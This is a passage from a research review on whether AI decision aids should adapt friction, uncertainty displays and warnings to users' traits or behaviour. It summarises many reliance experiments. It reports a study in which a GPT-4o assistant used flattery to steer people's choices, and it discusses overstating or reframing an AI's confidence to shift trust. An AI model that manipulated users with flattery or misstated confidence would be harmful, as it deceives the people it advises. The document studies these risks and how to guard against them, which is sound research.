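Everyone who received an accuracy, learning or combined policy got the version for their own level of need for cognition, so the experiments had no mismatched condition. They also had no condition using a policy that the program had learned without the trait, and the fixed designs were not the best single policy available. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from knowing a person's need for cognition.

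Need for cognition probably contributed little to accuracy, since the two groups' policies were so similar. A policy without it might even have been better, because it would have had 32 states instead of 64 and twice the data for each estimate, about 27 answers. Each characteristic a designer adds makes the estimates noisier, so it has to improve predictions enough to make up for the added noise.

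For learning, the trait changed the policy, but this doesn't mean that either group needed its own version. The program always picks the kind of help with the highest estimate, even if the next best is almost as good. The learning policies also didn't outperform constant recommendations, so there is no clear gain that the trait could explain.

Much of the success on accuracy probably came from another feature of the state, which was whether the AI was right on each question. Like the system in the driving simulation, the policies had information that a real adviser lacks, and they could use it to withhold the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they did it to keep the experiment simple. A real system would have only an estimate of its own accuracy, so it would sometimes withhold good advice and show bad advice, and its advantage over constant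 recommendations would shrink.

A direct test would add the mismatched condition and a shared policy, and use a realistic estimate of the AI's uncertainty. If the shared policy did as well as the matched ones, designers could drop the questionnaire.

### Later tests, including language models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give little support for stricter friction. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave some of the reasoning for the user to fill in. It reports two studies, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest paths through networks and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance, but full explanations reduced it more. People high in need for cognition benefited more from explanations. Full explanations probably made checking easier, so these results fit the view that people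 accept mistakes because checking is too much trouble.

Users of language models often have to judge a long text instead of a single recommendation. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Others had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

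Over-reliance was lowest with the question about assumptions and highest with the what-if question, a significant difference. Neither question differed detectably from having no friction. The choice of question seems to matter, and a poorly chosen one may be no better than none. Asking both questions didn't detectably help either, which counts against the idea that more friction is better.

The results on need for cognition are hard to interpret. In the raw data, participants were most accurate with the assumptions question, followed by both questions, no question and the what-if question. A statistical model that adjusted for the task and for personal characteristics gave the reverse order. It also estimated that tasks with errors were easier than tasks without errors, although participants had done worse on the tasks with errors. Both reversals would make sense if the model was predicting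 wrong answers instead of right ones.

Ghosh and colleagues report a marginal link in this model between higher need for cognition and greater accuracy. If the model was reversed, people who enjoy thinking were slightly less accurate. Correcting it would also remove another odd result, that people who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking appeared less accurate. Either way, the link with need for cognition is too weak to justify giving people different amounts of friction.

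Stricter friction can also demand the wrong kind of effort. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, gave 24 people short writing tasks with six versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. One made users draft their own response before seeing the chatbot's. Another blurred the text unless users held down four keys at once. All six versions increased workload and completion time, and made people feel the writing was more their own.

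The effort was useful when it went into planning or interpreting the text, but it got in the way when it went into operating the interface. The same restriction could help one person and obstruct another, depending on what they were trying to do. Chen and Gero also considered making users wait longer for responses, but dropped the idea because long waits seemed likely to feel like a punishment in a conversation of many short turns. A designer who wants stricter friction for people who dislike effortful thinking would need to make sure it encourages them to think and doesn't just make the chatbot more annoying.

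In an experiment reported in *AI Watchdog* (2026), an assistant based on GPT-4o used tactics such as flattery to try to steer 150 people towards particular choices as they planned a trip and a work presentation. Without protection, they followed its recommendations 72 per cent of the time. Just showing a warning at the moment of the attempt reduced this to 54 per cent, and also requiring a written response brought no detectable further benefit.

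With only 30 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from writing. Even so, a short warning takes little effort to read, so it should also suit people low in need for cognition. Its usefulness depends on detecting the attempts, which a second language model did in this experiment. The model's output matched the script on where the attempts occurred roughly 80 per cent of the time.

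## Should people with different dispositions see uncertainty differently?

Friction slows users on every answer, even those that need no checking. An uncertainty display can instead direct their effort to the answers most likely to be wrong.

### What a display can vary

An AI might classify a mole as benign and estimate a 70 per cent chance that it is right. It can show that estimate as a number, a word such as "medium", or a picture. Marshall and Filtness, with colleagues at Loughborough University, showed drivers in a simulator both a stylised heartbeat and a number.

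A program can show uncertainty about a quantity by giving a range. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that recommended working hours to 51 drivers who carry passengers or deliveries for platforms such as Uber. Some saw a single estimate of their earnings, while others also saw a pessimistic and an optimistic figure. The ranges increased trust, although the researchers had expected them to reduce it by exposing the tool's imprecision.

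Designers also choose when to show uncertainty. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) suggests changing the presentation at set levels of confidence, and generally hiding results when confidence is low. A tailored system could warn a trusting user whenever confidence falls below 80 per cent, for example, and a wary user only when it falls below 60 per cent.

### What makes a confidence figure useful

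Users first need to know what a confidence figure means. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during a single interview, so a designer could hardly match the display to each person's interpretation.

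Users also need a better option when the AI's confidence is low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence information didn't improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

Finally, the figure has to be accurate. An AI's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when it isn't. Three groups of 42 people identified American cities from photographs with help from an AI. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time for every group, but the average confidence it showed differed between groups.

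| Average confidence shown | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Only 29 per cent of the first group and 26 per cent of the third noticed that the confidence was wrong. In a second experiment, the researchers told people about the mismatch and gave them feedback on their answers during practice. About three quarters then recognised it. But they also lost trust in the AI's answers, even though these were as accurate as before, and gained no more from its advice.

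Calibration alone doesn't help people decide which answers to reject. An AI that is right 70 per cent of the time and reports 70 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but people can't use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. For that, confidence also has to be higher for right answers. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people logic puzzles and advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when right advice was labelled high and wrong advice low, but by only two points when the labels were reversed. The paper calls the first case calibrated, but high confidence there always meant the advice was right, whereas even a well-calibrated AI is sometimes confident and wrong.

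### Uncertainty in the answers of language models

A language model's answer may combine solid facts with one doubtful step, which a single uncertainty score would hide. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) therefore compared uncertainty displays with different levels of detail in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty display, while the others saw a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading behind individual words.

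| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Individual words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Shading each word by how likely the model had been to choose it significantly increased agreement with the answers. Agreement rose by about the same amount for right and wrong answers, so the shading did not make people better at spotting mistakes. The likelihood of a word depends on phrasing as well as on facts.

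People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps agreed with the AI about as often as those with no display, but they searched the web less and clicked on a source link for 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent. They seem to have used the model's scores in place of outside evidence.

No display significantly changed accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that the model's scores were overconfident, in which case showing them in more detail couldn't help much. The displays also used different methods of estimating uncertainty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail.

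Larger samples don't suggest a strong effect either. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Confidence indicators and sources had small effects on how people judged the chatbot, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers regardless of what was displayed with them.

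### Does the best display depend on the user?

People react differently to the same display. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), an automated vehicle showed pedestrians how confident it was. Twelve participants said that communicating uncertainty would make them trust the vehicle more, and eight said they would trust it less. But these reactions don't necessarily reflect a stable trait.

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) studied both uncertainty displays and user characteristics. Fifty people judged 15 photographs of moles, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then change their answer. The diagnosis came with no confidence information, the AI's raw percentage, a calibrated percentage or a frequency. In the frequency version, people might read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar moles benign and be right about 51 of those 72.

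Only people who saw frequencies switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was higher, but seeing frequencies didn't reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with them, people switched 57 per cent of the time with frequencies and 44 per cent with no display, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Part of the problem was the AI's confidence. It classified one cancerous mole as benign with 94 per cent raw confidence, although 86 per cent of participants had initially recognised the cancer.

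Older participants switched more often, as did those who said they were familiar with statistics. Each extra point of familiarity on a five-point scale roughly doubled the odds of switching. Self-reported trust in AI made no detectable difference. But these results pool all four displays and both right and wrong advice, so they can't show which display would help whom. The experiment was also too small to find out, with about a dozen people per display.

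In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) report a crossover interaction involving need for cognition. They reanalysed data from 242 people in two experiments, their earlier one on loans and another on screening job applicants. Everyone saw the AI's confidence. Some also saw how much each fact about the applicant had counted, and others saw a more general account of the AI's rules.

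When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, people low in need for cognition copied it less often if they saw the individual facts, while people high in need for cognition copied it more often (p = 0.041 for the interaction). The size of the effect is unclear. In the paper's text, copying fell from 28 to 11 per cent in the low group and rose from 17 to 24 per cent in the high group, but the published coefficients, which use the hiring task as the baseline, imply a fall from 81 to 62 per cent and a rise from 67 to 80 per cent.

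The result also rests on only 133 decisions, although the loan experiment alone should have supplied nearly 300, with two such cases per person. A table heading suggests that the analysis kept only people with especially high or low scores, but the paper describes a median split.

Even if the crossover is real, tailoring might gain little. Cau and Spano suggest withholding or reframing the individual facts for people high in need for cognition when confidence is low. Based on the hiring coefficients, showing them general rules instead would cut their acceptance of wrong advice by about 13 percentage points. But across the whole sample, people shown general rules also accepted about nine points less of the right advice at low confidence. If half of the low-confidence advice is right, the high group would make about two more correct decisions per hundred such cases. The low group would see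 the individual facts with or without tailoring, so the average gain across both groups would be about one per hundred.

This study varied the explanation but not the confidence display, so it doesn't show that anyone needs a different uncertainty display. It does show how strongly confidence affects people. When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds of a correct decision. In the original loan experiment, Cau and Spano found that high confidence more than tripled the odds of following the AI, even though they had chosen cases in which confident advice was wrong as often as unconfident advice.

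Automated driving offers a close parallel. In *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured trust propensity and neuroticism in two simulator experiments on takeover warnings. Trust propensity had a stable influence on trust. Drivers trusted the car more when a request to monitor the road came before the request to take control. Neuroticism made a difference when the warning was a countdown, compared with one that described the content. But a takeover request doesn't display a probability, and more trust doesn't mean that drivers take over at the right moments.

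No published experiment appears to have assigned people an uncertainty display according to their trust propensity, personality or need for cognition. Such an experiment would need to compare matched displays, mismatched displays and the single display that works best overall, all based on the same probabilities. The AI's confidence would need to be calibrated and vary widely between cases. Participants would also estimate how likely each answer was to be wrong, so that researchers could tell whether a display changed their understanding or only their willingness to accept the AI's answers.

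If tailoring gains only about one correct decision in a hundred, the experiment would also need thousands of participants.

### Showing the same 70 per cent in two ways

Suppose Ada, who accepts almost all of an AI's advice, and Ben, who rejects much of it, receive the same diagnosis from the AI, which accurately states its confidence as 70 per cent. Ada's screen turns red and shows a warning that three in ten such diagnoses are wrong, while Ben's stays green and shows the equivalent statement that seven in ten are right.

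What Ada and Ben come to believe determines whether their displays differ only in emphasis. Suppose the true chance of a mistake is 30 per cent, but with a plain display Ada would estimate 10 per cent and Ben 50. If the tailored displays bring both estimates to 30, they have corrected two misunderstandings. But if Ada already understood the plain display correctly and the red screen raises her estimate to 50 per cent, it has misinformed her even though every word on it is true. A trust questionnaire can't distinguish these cases, because someone can know the risk exactly and still choose to accept the advice.

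Some versions misstate the probability more directly. Calling the diagnosis "low confidence" for Ada and "high confidence" for Ben puts the same probability at two points on one scale. These labels have no agreed meaning, since researchers have described 75 per cent as both high and medium, according to Fregosi and colleagues. But Ada will assume that her label describes the diagnosis, when it partly depends on her disposition. Showing her 60 per cent and Ben 80 per cent would be false.

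The best argument for such distortion is that it might work. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment in which overstating an AI's confidence, based on a model of how people respond to it, improved their final decisions. But people may eventually notice, and in Li and colleagues' second experiment, those who learned that the confidence was wrong also came to distrust the answers. Li and colleagues also warn that adjusting confidence to a user's trust could manipulate people into harmful choices.

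Choosing between truthful formats can raise a similar problem. Cao and colleagues imagine a system that shows percentages to a user who seems likely to reject good advice, and frequencies once that user trusts it more. In their experiment, the AI's confidence didn't affect how often people who saw percentages switched to its advice. So the system would choose the less informative format because users accept more advice when they see it.

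An honest warning can also fail to help. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), showing the uncertainty in a forecast made schedulers less confident in their decisions, but their confidence was not significantly related to their performance. Ada's red screen helps only if it leads her to check the diagnosis and she is skilled enough to check it well.

Suppose her checks catch half of the wrong diagnoses but also make her reject a tenth of the right ones. Among 100 diagnoses at 70 per cent confidence, checking reduces her errors from 30 to 22. At 95 per cent confidence, it raises them from 5 to 12. If all errors are equally serious, checking helps her only when confidence is below about 83 per cent.

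That threshold depends on how well Ada checks, not on her trust propensity. If Ben checks equally well, the same threshold applies to him, though he may need less prompting. A designer could therefore start the warnings at the same confidence level for both and make Ada's more prominent, as long as tests confirm that she still understands 70 per cent as 70 per cent.

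## Is a trait questionnaire or early behaviour the better guide?

Before a system can show Ada more prominent warnings than Ben, it has to determine that Ada accepts nearly everything it suggests and Ben doesn't. It could ask them, infer this from their writing, or observe what they do with its advice.

| Source of information | Cost to the user | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire on personality or trust | A few minutes, once | Before the first decision |
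| Personality inferred from text or chat | No effort, but the system must read the user's writing | Before the first decision, if the user has written enough |
| Rating of current trust | One question after each decision | After the first decision |
| Choices in the task | None | After the first decision, and more with each one |
| Probe questions, where the system gives wrong advice on purpose | Time spent on test cases | After a few minutes |

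### Scores taken before the first decision

*How Much Trust is Enough* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring people's trust in a system before they use it, to spot problems in advance. On the Human-Computer Trust Scale, people rate their agreement with nine statements about the system, such as that it is risky to use, from 1 to 5. Their score is the average rating, with the ratings for risk reversed. A score of 2.30 or less indicates too little trust, and 3.61 or more indicates too much.

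To set these limits, the researchers showed 938 people a short video about facial recognition, used either by the police or for payments. Participants filled in the scale and described their trust in words, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers merged neighbouring descriptions until the average scores of the remaining four groups differed reliably. They treated the lowest group as trusting too little and the highest as trusting too much.

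The limits don't depend on how reliable the system is. Someone who agrees with all seven favourable statements and is neutral about the two risk statements scores 3.78, which counts as too much trust even if the system never fails. The limits also sort people poorly. In the larger of the two studies, the highest group averaged 3.68, and the spread of scores implies that nearly half of its members scored below 3.61. Participants made no decisions with either system, so nobody knows whether high scorers would accept more wrong advice. Beltrão and colleagues present the ranges as a starting point that researchers should interpret in context.

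A language model could estimate users' personality from their emails or earlier chats instead of asking them questions, perhaps without their knowledge. But if the estimates contain no other relevant information, they will predict reliance less well than a questionnaire does. Suppose they correlate at 0.6 with questionnaire scores, and the scores correlate at 0.22 with reliance. The estimates would then correlate with reliance at only 0.6 × 0.22, or about 0.13, and explain less than 2 per cent of the variation in reliance between people. The 0.6 is only an illustration, and 0.22 is generous, because *Knowing About Knowing* found that correlation between trust propensity and stated trust, not reliance.

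A user's messages may also contain more direct evidence, such as how often the user disputes an answer or asks for a source. A system can adapt to this behaviour without estimating the user's personality.

### A questionnaire compared with a single choice

*Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) compared a questionnaire with behaviour in three existing datasets. Participants searched buildings with a simulated robot, which went in first and recommended whether to put on protective gear. Putting on the gear delayed them a little, while meeting a threat without it delayed them a lot.

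Before the task, participants completed a 12-item inventory of their disposition to trust. Its items are about other people, such as "In general, most folks keep their promises". Other researchers had developed it to study how people deal with an unfamiliar online shop, and tested it against people's stated intentions rather than their behaviour.

Gurney and colleagues used the inventory to predict how often each person would follow the robot after the first building. They then made the same prediction from whether the person had followed its first recommendation.

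| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 198 online workers | 53 military cadets | 148 online workers |
| Later recommendations | 23 | 119 | 44 |
| Change in later compliance per extra point on the inventory | +0.7 points (not significant) | +0.4 points (not significant) | −5.2 points |
| Change if the person followed the first recommendation | +8.6 points | +4.3 points | +11.5 points |
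| Variation explained by experimental conditions alone | 42.0% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Conditions and inventory | 42.2% | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| Conditions and first choice | 45.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| Conditions, inventory and first choice | 45.3% | 16.5% | 17.7% |

Participants' first choice predicted their later compliance in all three datasets. Questionnaire scores explained almost none of the variation in compliance in the first two, and in the third, people who scored higher followed the robot less. The researchers had no data that could explain this reversal. A designer who expected trusting people to follow the robot more would have given stronger warnings to the people who followed it less.

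But the first choice was only a slightly better guide. In the third dataset, predictions based only on the experimental conditions had a typical error of 19.3 percentage points, and adding the first choice reduced this to 18.5. Using behaviour over the first seven buildings, which included the robot's first mistake, reduced the error for the remaining buildings from 20 points to 18. In the second dataset, compliance over the whole first mission of 15 buildings did not predict behaviour in later missions, perhaps because the cadets got a different robot each time. The first choice alone did better in that dataset, which is odd, so that result may be partly luck.

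In the first dataset, the robot's reliability and explanations together accounted for 42 per cent of the variation, far more than either measure of the user added. Designers might therefore gain more from improving the robot than from studying its users.

Predicting compliance also differs from predicting appropriate reliance. In the third dataset, the robot made only five mistakes in 45 buildings, so following it was nearly always right. A person's first choice indicated how much advice they would accept, but not whether they would notice the mistakes.

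### Is over-reliance a stable habit?

Siddharth Swaroop, working with Buçinca, Gajos and Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard, studied over-reliance in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024). Participants played doctors treating aliens. Each alien was a logic puzzle, with a list of symptoms and a set of rules for choosing a medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a less effective one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. The researchers counted an answer as over-reliance when it matched an AI recommendation that wasn't the best medicine.

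They ran two experiments, with 159 and 316 people, and split those who received AI advice into a more over-reliant half and a less over-reliant half. In both experiments, a person's group in the first half of the session predicted their group in the second (p < 0.0001). If the groups were equal in size, the published statistics imply that about 70 per cent of people stayed in the same group, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Some of the switching was probably noise, because at the pace they worked, participants saw only about three to six flawed recommendations in each ten minutes.

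Over-reliance also depended on the situation. In the first experiment, a timer ran during alternate five-minute shifts. When the first shift had no timer, behaviour in that shift didn't predict who would over-rely in the later ones (p = 0.64), though this test included only 41 people. In the second experiment, people who immediately saw the AI's advice over-relied on it 59 per cent of the time with a timer and 41 per cent without. A doctor's behaviour on a quiet afternoon may therefore be a poor guide to how the same doctor will use AI advice in a crowded emergency room.

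In their second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues found that neither the Big Five traits nor need for cognition significantly predicted over-reliance. The results closest to significance were for neuroticism (p = 0.07) and need for cognition (p = 0.10) among people without a timer, with over-reliers tending to score lower on both. With about 138 people in each test, the researchers had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.24 or larger. They also measured need for cognition with just four questions, so weaker links remain possible.

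### Finding over-reliers with two questions

If over-reliance is fairly stable but can't be identified from personality, a system could test for it. The follow-up study, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025), tried this. It used the same aliens but added probe questions, on which the AI deliberately gave wrong advice. In the first of two experiments, with 147 people, every fourth question during the first ten minutes was a probe.

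Easy probes separated over-reliers from other users better than hard ones, because most people are tempted to lean on the AI when a question is hard. After two probes, which took about six minutes to reach, the researchers could tell the two groups apart with 92 per cent accuracy. Accuracy stayed the same when the prediction also used response times, need for cognition and openness.

The researchers defined over-reliers by their behaviour in the first half of the session, which is also when the probes appeared. The 92 per cent figure therefore measures how well two probes sum up those ten minutes, not necessarily how well they predict the next ten. There were also four types of probe, and if the figure comes only from people who received the best type, it rests on about 37 participants.

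The links between personality and over-reliance changed from one experiment to the next. In the first, over-reliers were lower in need for cognition and openness. In the second, with 526 people, neither result was significant. Over-reliers were instead more agreeable and less neurotic, and they scored lower on a questionnaire measuring open-mindedness, or willingness to consider other opinions. The lower neuroticism matches the tendency in the 2024 data, and open-mindedness was a new measure that deserves another test. A design rule based on the first experiment's traits would have been of little use in the second.

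### Does adapting to over-reliance help?

The second experiment tested whether the classification was useful. After two probes, the system gave each person one of four policies. The policy for over-reliers showed the AI's advice only when the AI was certain. The policy for everyone else always showed the advice, but on easy questions where the AI was certain, people had to answer first. Some participants received the policy for their own group, some received the other group's, some always saw the advice immediately, and for the rest the system chose the type of help at random.

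| Policy | Over-reliers | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own group's policy | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| Other group's policy | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Advice always shown immediately | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random help | −10 | +9 | 0 |

The numbers are participants' accuracy minus the AI's, in percentage points. Over-reliers did significantly better with their own policy than with any other. The differences among the remaining participants were not significant, and neither was the overall effect of policy (p = 0.11).

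This design has both a matched and a mismatched condition, and always showing the advice serves as a simple single interface. On average, tailoring did no better than that interface. The table also suggests that hiding uncertain advice from everyone would work better. Under that policy, over-reliers scored 3 points above the AI and the others scored 8 points above it. Weighted by group size, the average is nearly 6 points above the AI, compared with 4 for the tailored version. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to classify users.

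The others also worked faster with the over-reliers' policy, taking 40 seconds per question rather than 51 with their own, and found it more helpful. But the policy's success depended on information that real systems lack. The researchers treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its answer was wrong, so the policy hid the AI's worst mistakes.

Adapting early may also have changed the behaviour the system was adapting to. In the first experiment, participants saw a random mixture of help for ten minutes, and those who weren't over-reliers seemed to learn to check the AI's answers. In the second, the mixture ended after about six minutes. Participants who weren't over-reliers then accepted 41 per cent of the AI's wrong answers under the policy chosen for their group, compared with 18 per cent if the random mixture continued. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a system can't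 classify users once and treat the label as fixed. Swaroop and colleagues recommend modelling each person's current strategy for using the AI.

### Responding to trust as it changes

A system could also ask users how much they trust it now. In *Adjust for Trust*, Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason gave people 30 problems each. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Participants answered first, saw a simulated AI's prediction and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

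These ratings were closely related to what people did next. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise. Across the different ratings, average trust had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 with how often people switched to the AI's answer.

Those correlations are much higher than any for personality, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all participants' decisions and correlated the averages at each level of trust, which removes most of the noise in individual choices. Pooling also mixes changes within a person with differences between people. If some participants always reported high trust and always followed the AI, they would raise the correlation even if nobody's trust changed.

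In the main experiments, the AI adapted to the latest rating. When the rating was 4 or below, it added an explanation supporting its answer. This reduced under-reliance, as already described, and improved final accuracy at those moments by 10 to 19 per cent. When the rating was 9 or 10, the AI gave reasons why it might be wrong. These counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 per cent and improved accuracy by 8 to 20 per cent. When the researchers used both kinds of explanation in the same session, each helped about as much as it had alone.

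Making people wait ten seconds before their final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Telling distrustful users that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds did not help, and the claim was untrue because the AI did no extra reasoning.

The researchers then replaced the simulated AI with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, and tested 30 people with the adaptive version and 30 without it. When trust was low or high, accuracy was 68 per cent with adaptation and 58 per cent without. Under-reliance at low trust was 44 per cent with adaptation and 65 per cent without, while over-reliance at high trust was 42 per cent with adaptation and 56 per cent without. These figures cover only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, so the benefit across all decisions would be smaller.

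Adapting to trust generally worked better than showing the same explanations every time. But people in the adaptive groups also saw explanations less often, and may have paid more attention to them as a result. The alien experiments point to such an effect, because when there was no timer, people over-relied more on immediate advice if they received it on only some questions than if they received it on all of them. *Adjust for Trust* would have needed a group that saw as many explanations at random moments to separate the effect of timing from that of rarity.

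The method also requires a rating after every decision, which few doctors would tolerate for long. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to estimate trust from the interaction alone. One of their formulas was:

τ<sub>t</sub> = r(2a<sub>t</sub> − 1) + (1 − r)τ<sub>t−1</sub>

Here τ<sub>t</sub> is the estimated trust after decision t, a<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and r sets how quickly the estimate changes. Everyone's estimate starts at zero. If r is 0.3, a right answer raises the estimate to 0.3, and a wrong answer next lowers it to −0.09.

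On new users, this estimate correlated at 0.43 with reported trust. None of the five methods detected moments of low or high trust well. Their F1 scores were 0.5 or lower out of 1. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases detected. With a score of 0.5, a system might miss half of the moments when a user trusts it too much and send half of its warnings at the wrong time.

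### Showing a cue only when it will help

Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, predict the user's next choice instead of using trust ratings. For each of 60 CAPTCHA images of distorted letters and numbers, participants chose whether to read it themselves or leave it to an AI. A reliance cue, here the AI's confidence, could help them choose.

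The researchers first collected decisions from 151 people who saw these cues at random. They trained a neural network on each person's history, including which images they had given to the AI, and it predicted choices with 81.6 per cent accuracy. For each new image, the network makes two predictions: the probability that the user will choose the AI without the cue (r<sub>0</sub>) and with it (r<sub>1</sub>). The system compares both with the AI's chance of success, p, and shows the cue if

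|r<sub>0</sub> − p| − |r<sub>1</sub> − p| ≥ threshold

The left side is how much the cue is expected to narrow the gap between the user's reliance on the AI and the AI's reliability. In one case, the AI had an 85 per cent chance of success. The network predicted that the participant would choose it 35 per cent of the time without the cue and 66 per cent with it. The cue would reduce the gap from 50 points to about 20, so the system showed it, and the participant correctly chose the AI.

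This approach failed on the same participant's previous image. The participant had just seen the AI make three mistakes, but the network predicted a 96 per cent chance that they would choose the AI, with or without the cue. The system therefore showed no cue, and the participant rejected the AI on an image it would have read correctly. The network had probably learned that most people trusted the AI on images with a blue background, and given too little weight to the mistakes this person had just seen.

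In a test with 52 new people, decisions stayed about equally good as the system showed fewer cues. When cues appeared at random, decisions got worse as the number of cues fell (p = 0.007 for the difference between the trends). *Adjust for Trust* lacked this random comparison. However, the random group came from the earlier data collection, so the researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at the same time. The benefit was fewer interruptions, which matters most for a robot that has to speak its warnings.

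Fukuchi and Yamada point out that their method ignores the user's own ability. People who read the images themselves were right 84 per cent of the time, but a user who reads only half of them correctly would still do better to rely on an AI with a 60 per cent chance of success.

### What can traits add?

All the systems that learn from behaviour start with no data on a new user. Fukuchi and Yamada's network has no history to use, and the trust formula starts everyone at zero. A trait score is available before the first decision, which may be an important one. If Lee and See are right about the feedback loop, a small difference at the start can also grow into a large one.

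The researchers who developed the disposition-to-trust inventory say it should predict early compliance. Gurney and colleagues tested this and found that it didn't significantly predict the first choice in any of the three datasets, nor compliance over the first five choices. In the largest dataset, which gives the most precise estimate, each extra point on the inventory changed the chance of following the first recommendation by somewhere between −2 and +7 percentage points. A questionnaire about trust in machines might do better than one about trust in people, but this would need to be tested on real first decisions.

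Designers can also observe users' behaviour before the first decision that matters. A hospital training doctors to use a diagnostic program could include a few old cases with known outcomes, with the program giving wrong advice on some of them. The doctors would know they were practising, which might make them more careful than usual, but no patient's treatment would depend on their answers.

A rough calculation shows that even one response to wrong advice can be a better guide than a trait. Suppose people accept wrong advice half of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between people, which is roughly the spread in the 2024 alien experiments. If each person's rate is stable, their responses to n pieces of wrong advice explain n/(n + 3) of the differences between people. One response therefore explains 25 per cent, and three explain half. A trait that correlates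 at 0.22 with the rate explains about 5 per cent. It adds less than 3 percentage points after one response and about 0.3 after ten.

However, a user's behaviour reveals over-reliance only when the AI's advice is wrong. If the AI is wrong once in five cases, the first informative response comes after about five decisions, but if it is wrong once in fifty, this may take weeks. The response also cannot be used until the advice is known to be wrong. A trait questionnaire is therefore most likely to be the better guide for very accurate systems and for systems that people use only once. Testing users with deliberately wrong advice would provide evidence sooner, but a designer can hardly do this to doctors treating real patients.

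Gurney and colleagues predicted people's later decisions from their first choice alone, then from that choice and a trait inventory together. Adding the inventory made no significant difference in two datasets (p = 0.50 and 0.71). In the third, it explained another 5 per cent of the variation (p = 0.003), but the relationship was unexpectedly negative. That result would be useful only if researchers predicted the same relationship in advance and then found it in new participants.

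Better prediction would still have to lead to better decisions. A direct test would compare three groups, each using a system that adapts to behaviour. The first group would all start with the best single interface, while the second would start with interfaces chosen from their trait scores. Both groups' systems would then adapt by the same rule. The third group's system would keep using trait scores alongside behaviour throughout. If traits help only at the start, the second group should make better decisions than the first for perhaps the first five cases, then lose its lead. If traits have lasting value, the third group should still be ahead of both after 20 or 30 cases, when the other two systems have had time to learn from their users' behaviour.

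## Does knowing a user's traits make an AI more persuasive?

Anyone who can predict how a user will respond to advice can also try to steer that user towards a particular answer, whether or not it is right. Personalised persuasion means using what the sender knows about the recipient to tailor a message that moves them towards a chosen position. Most experiments on it use questions without a correct answer, so they measure how much people change their positions, not whether they rely on advice appropriately.

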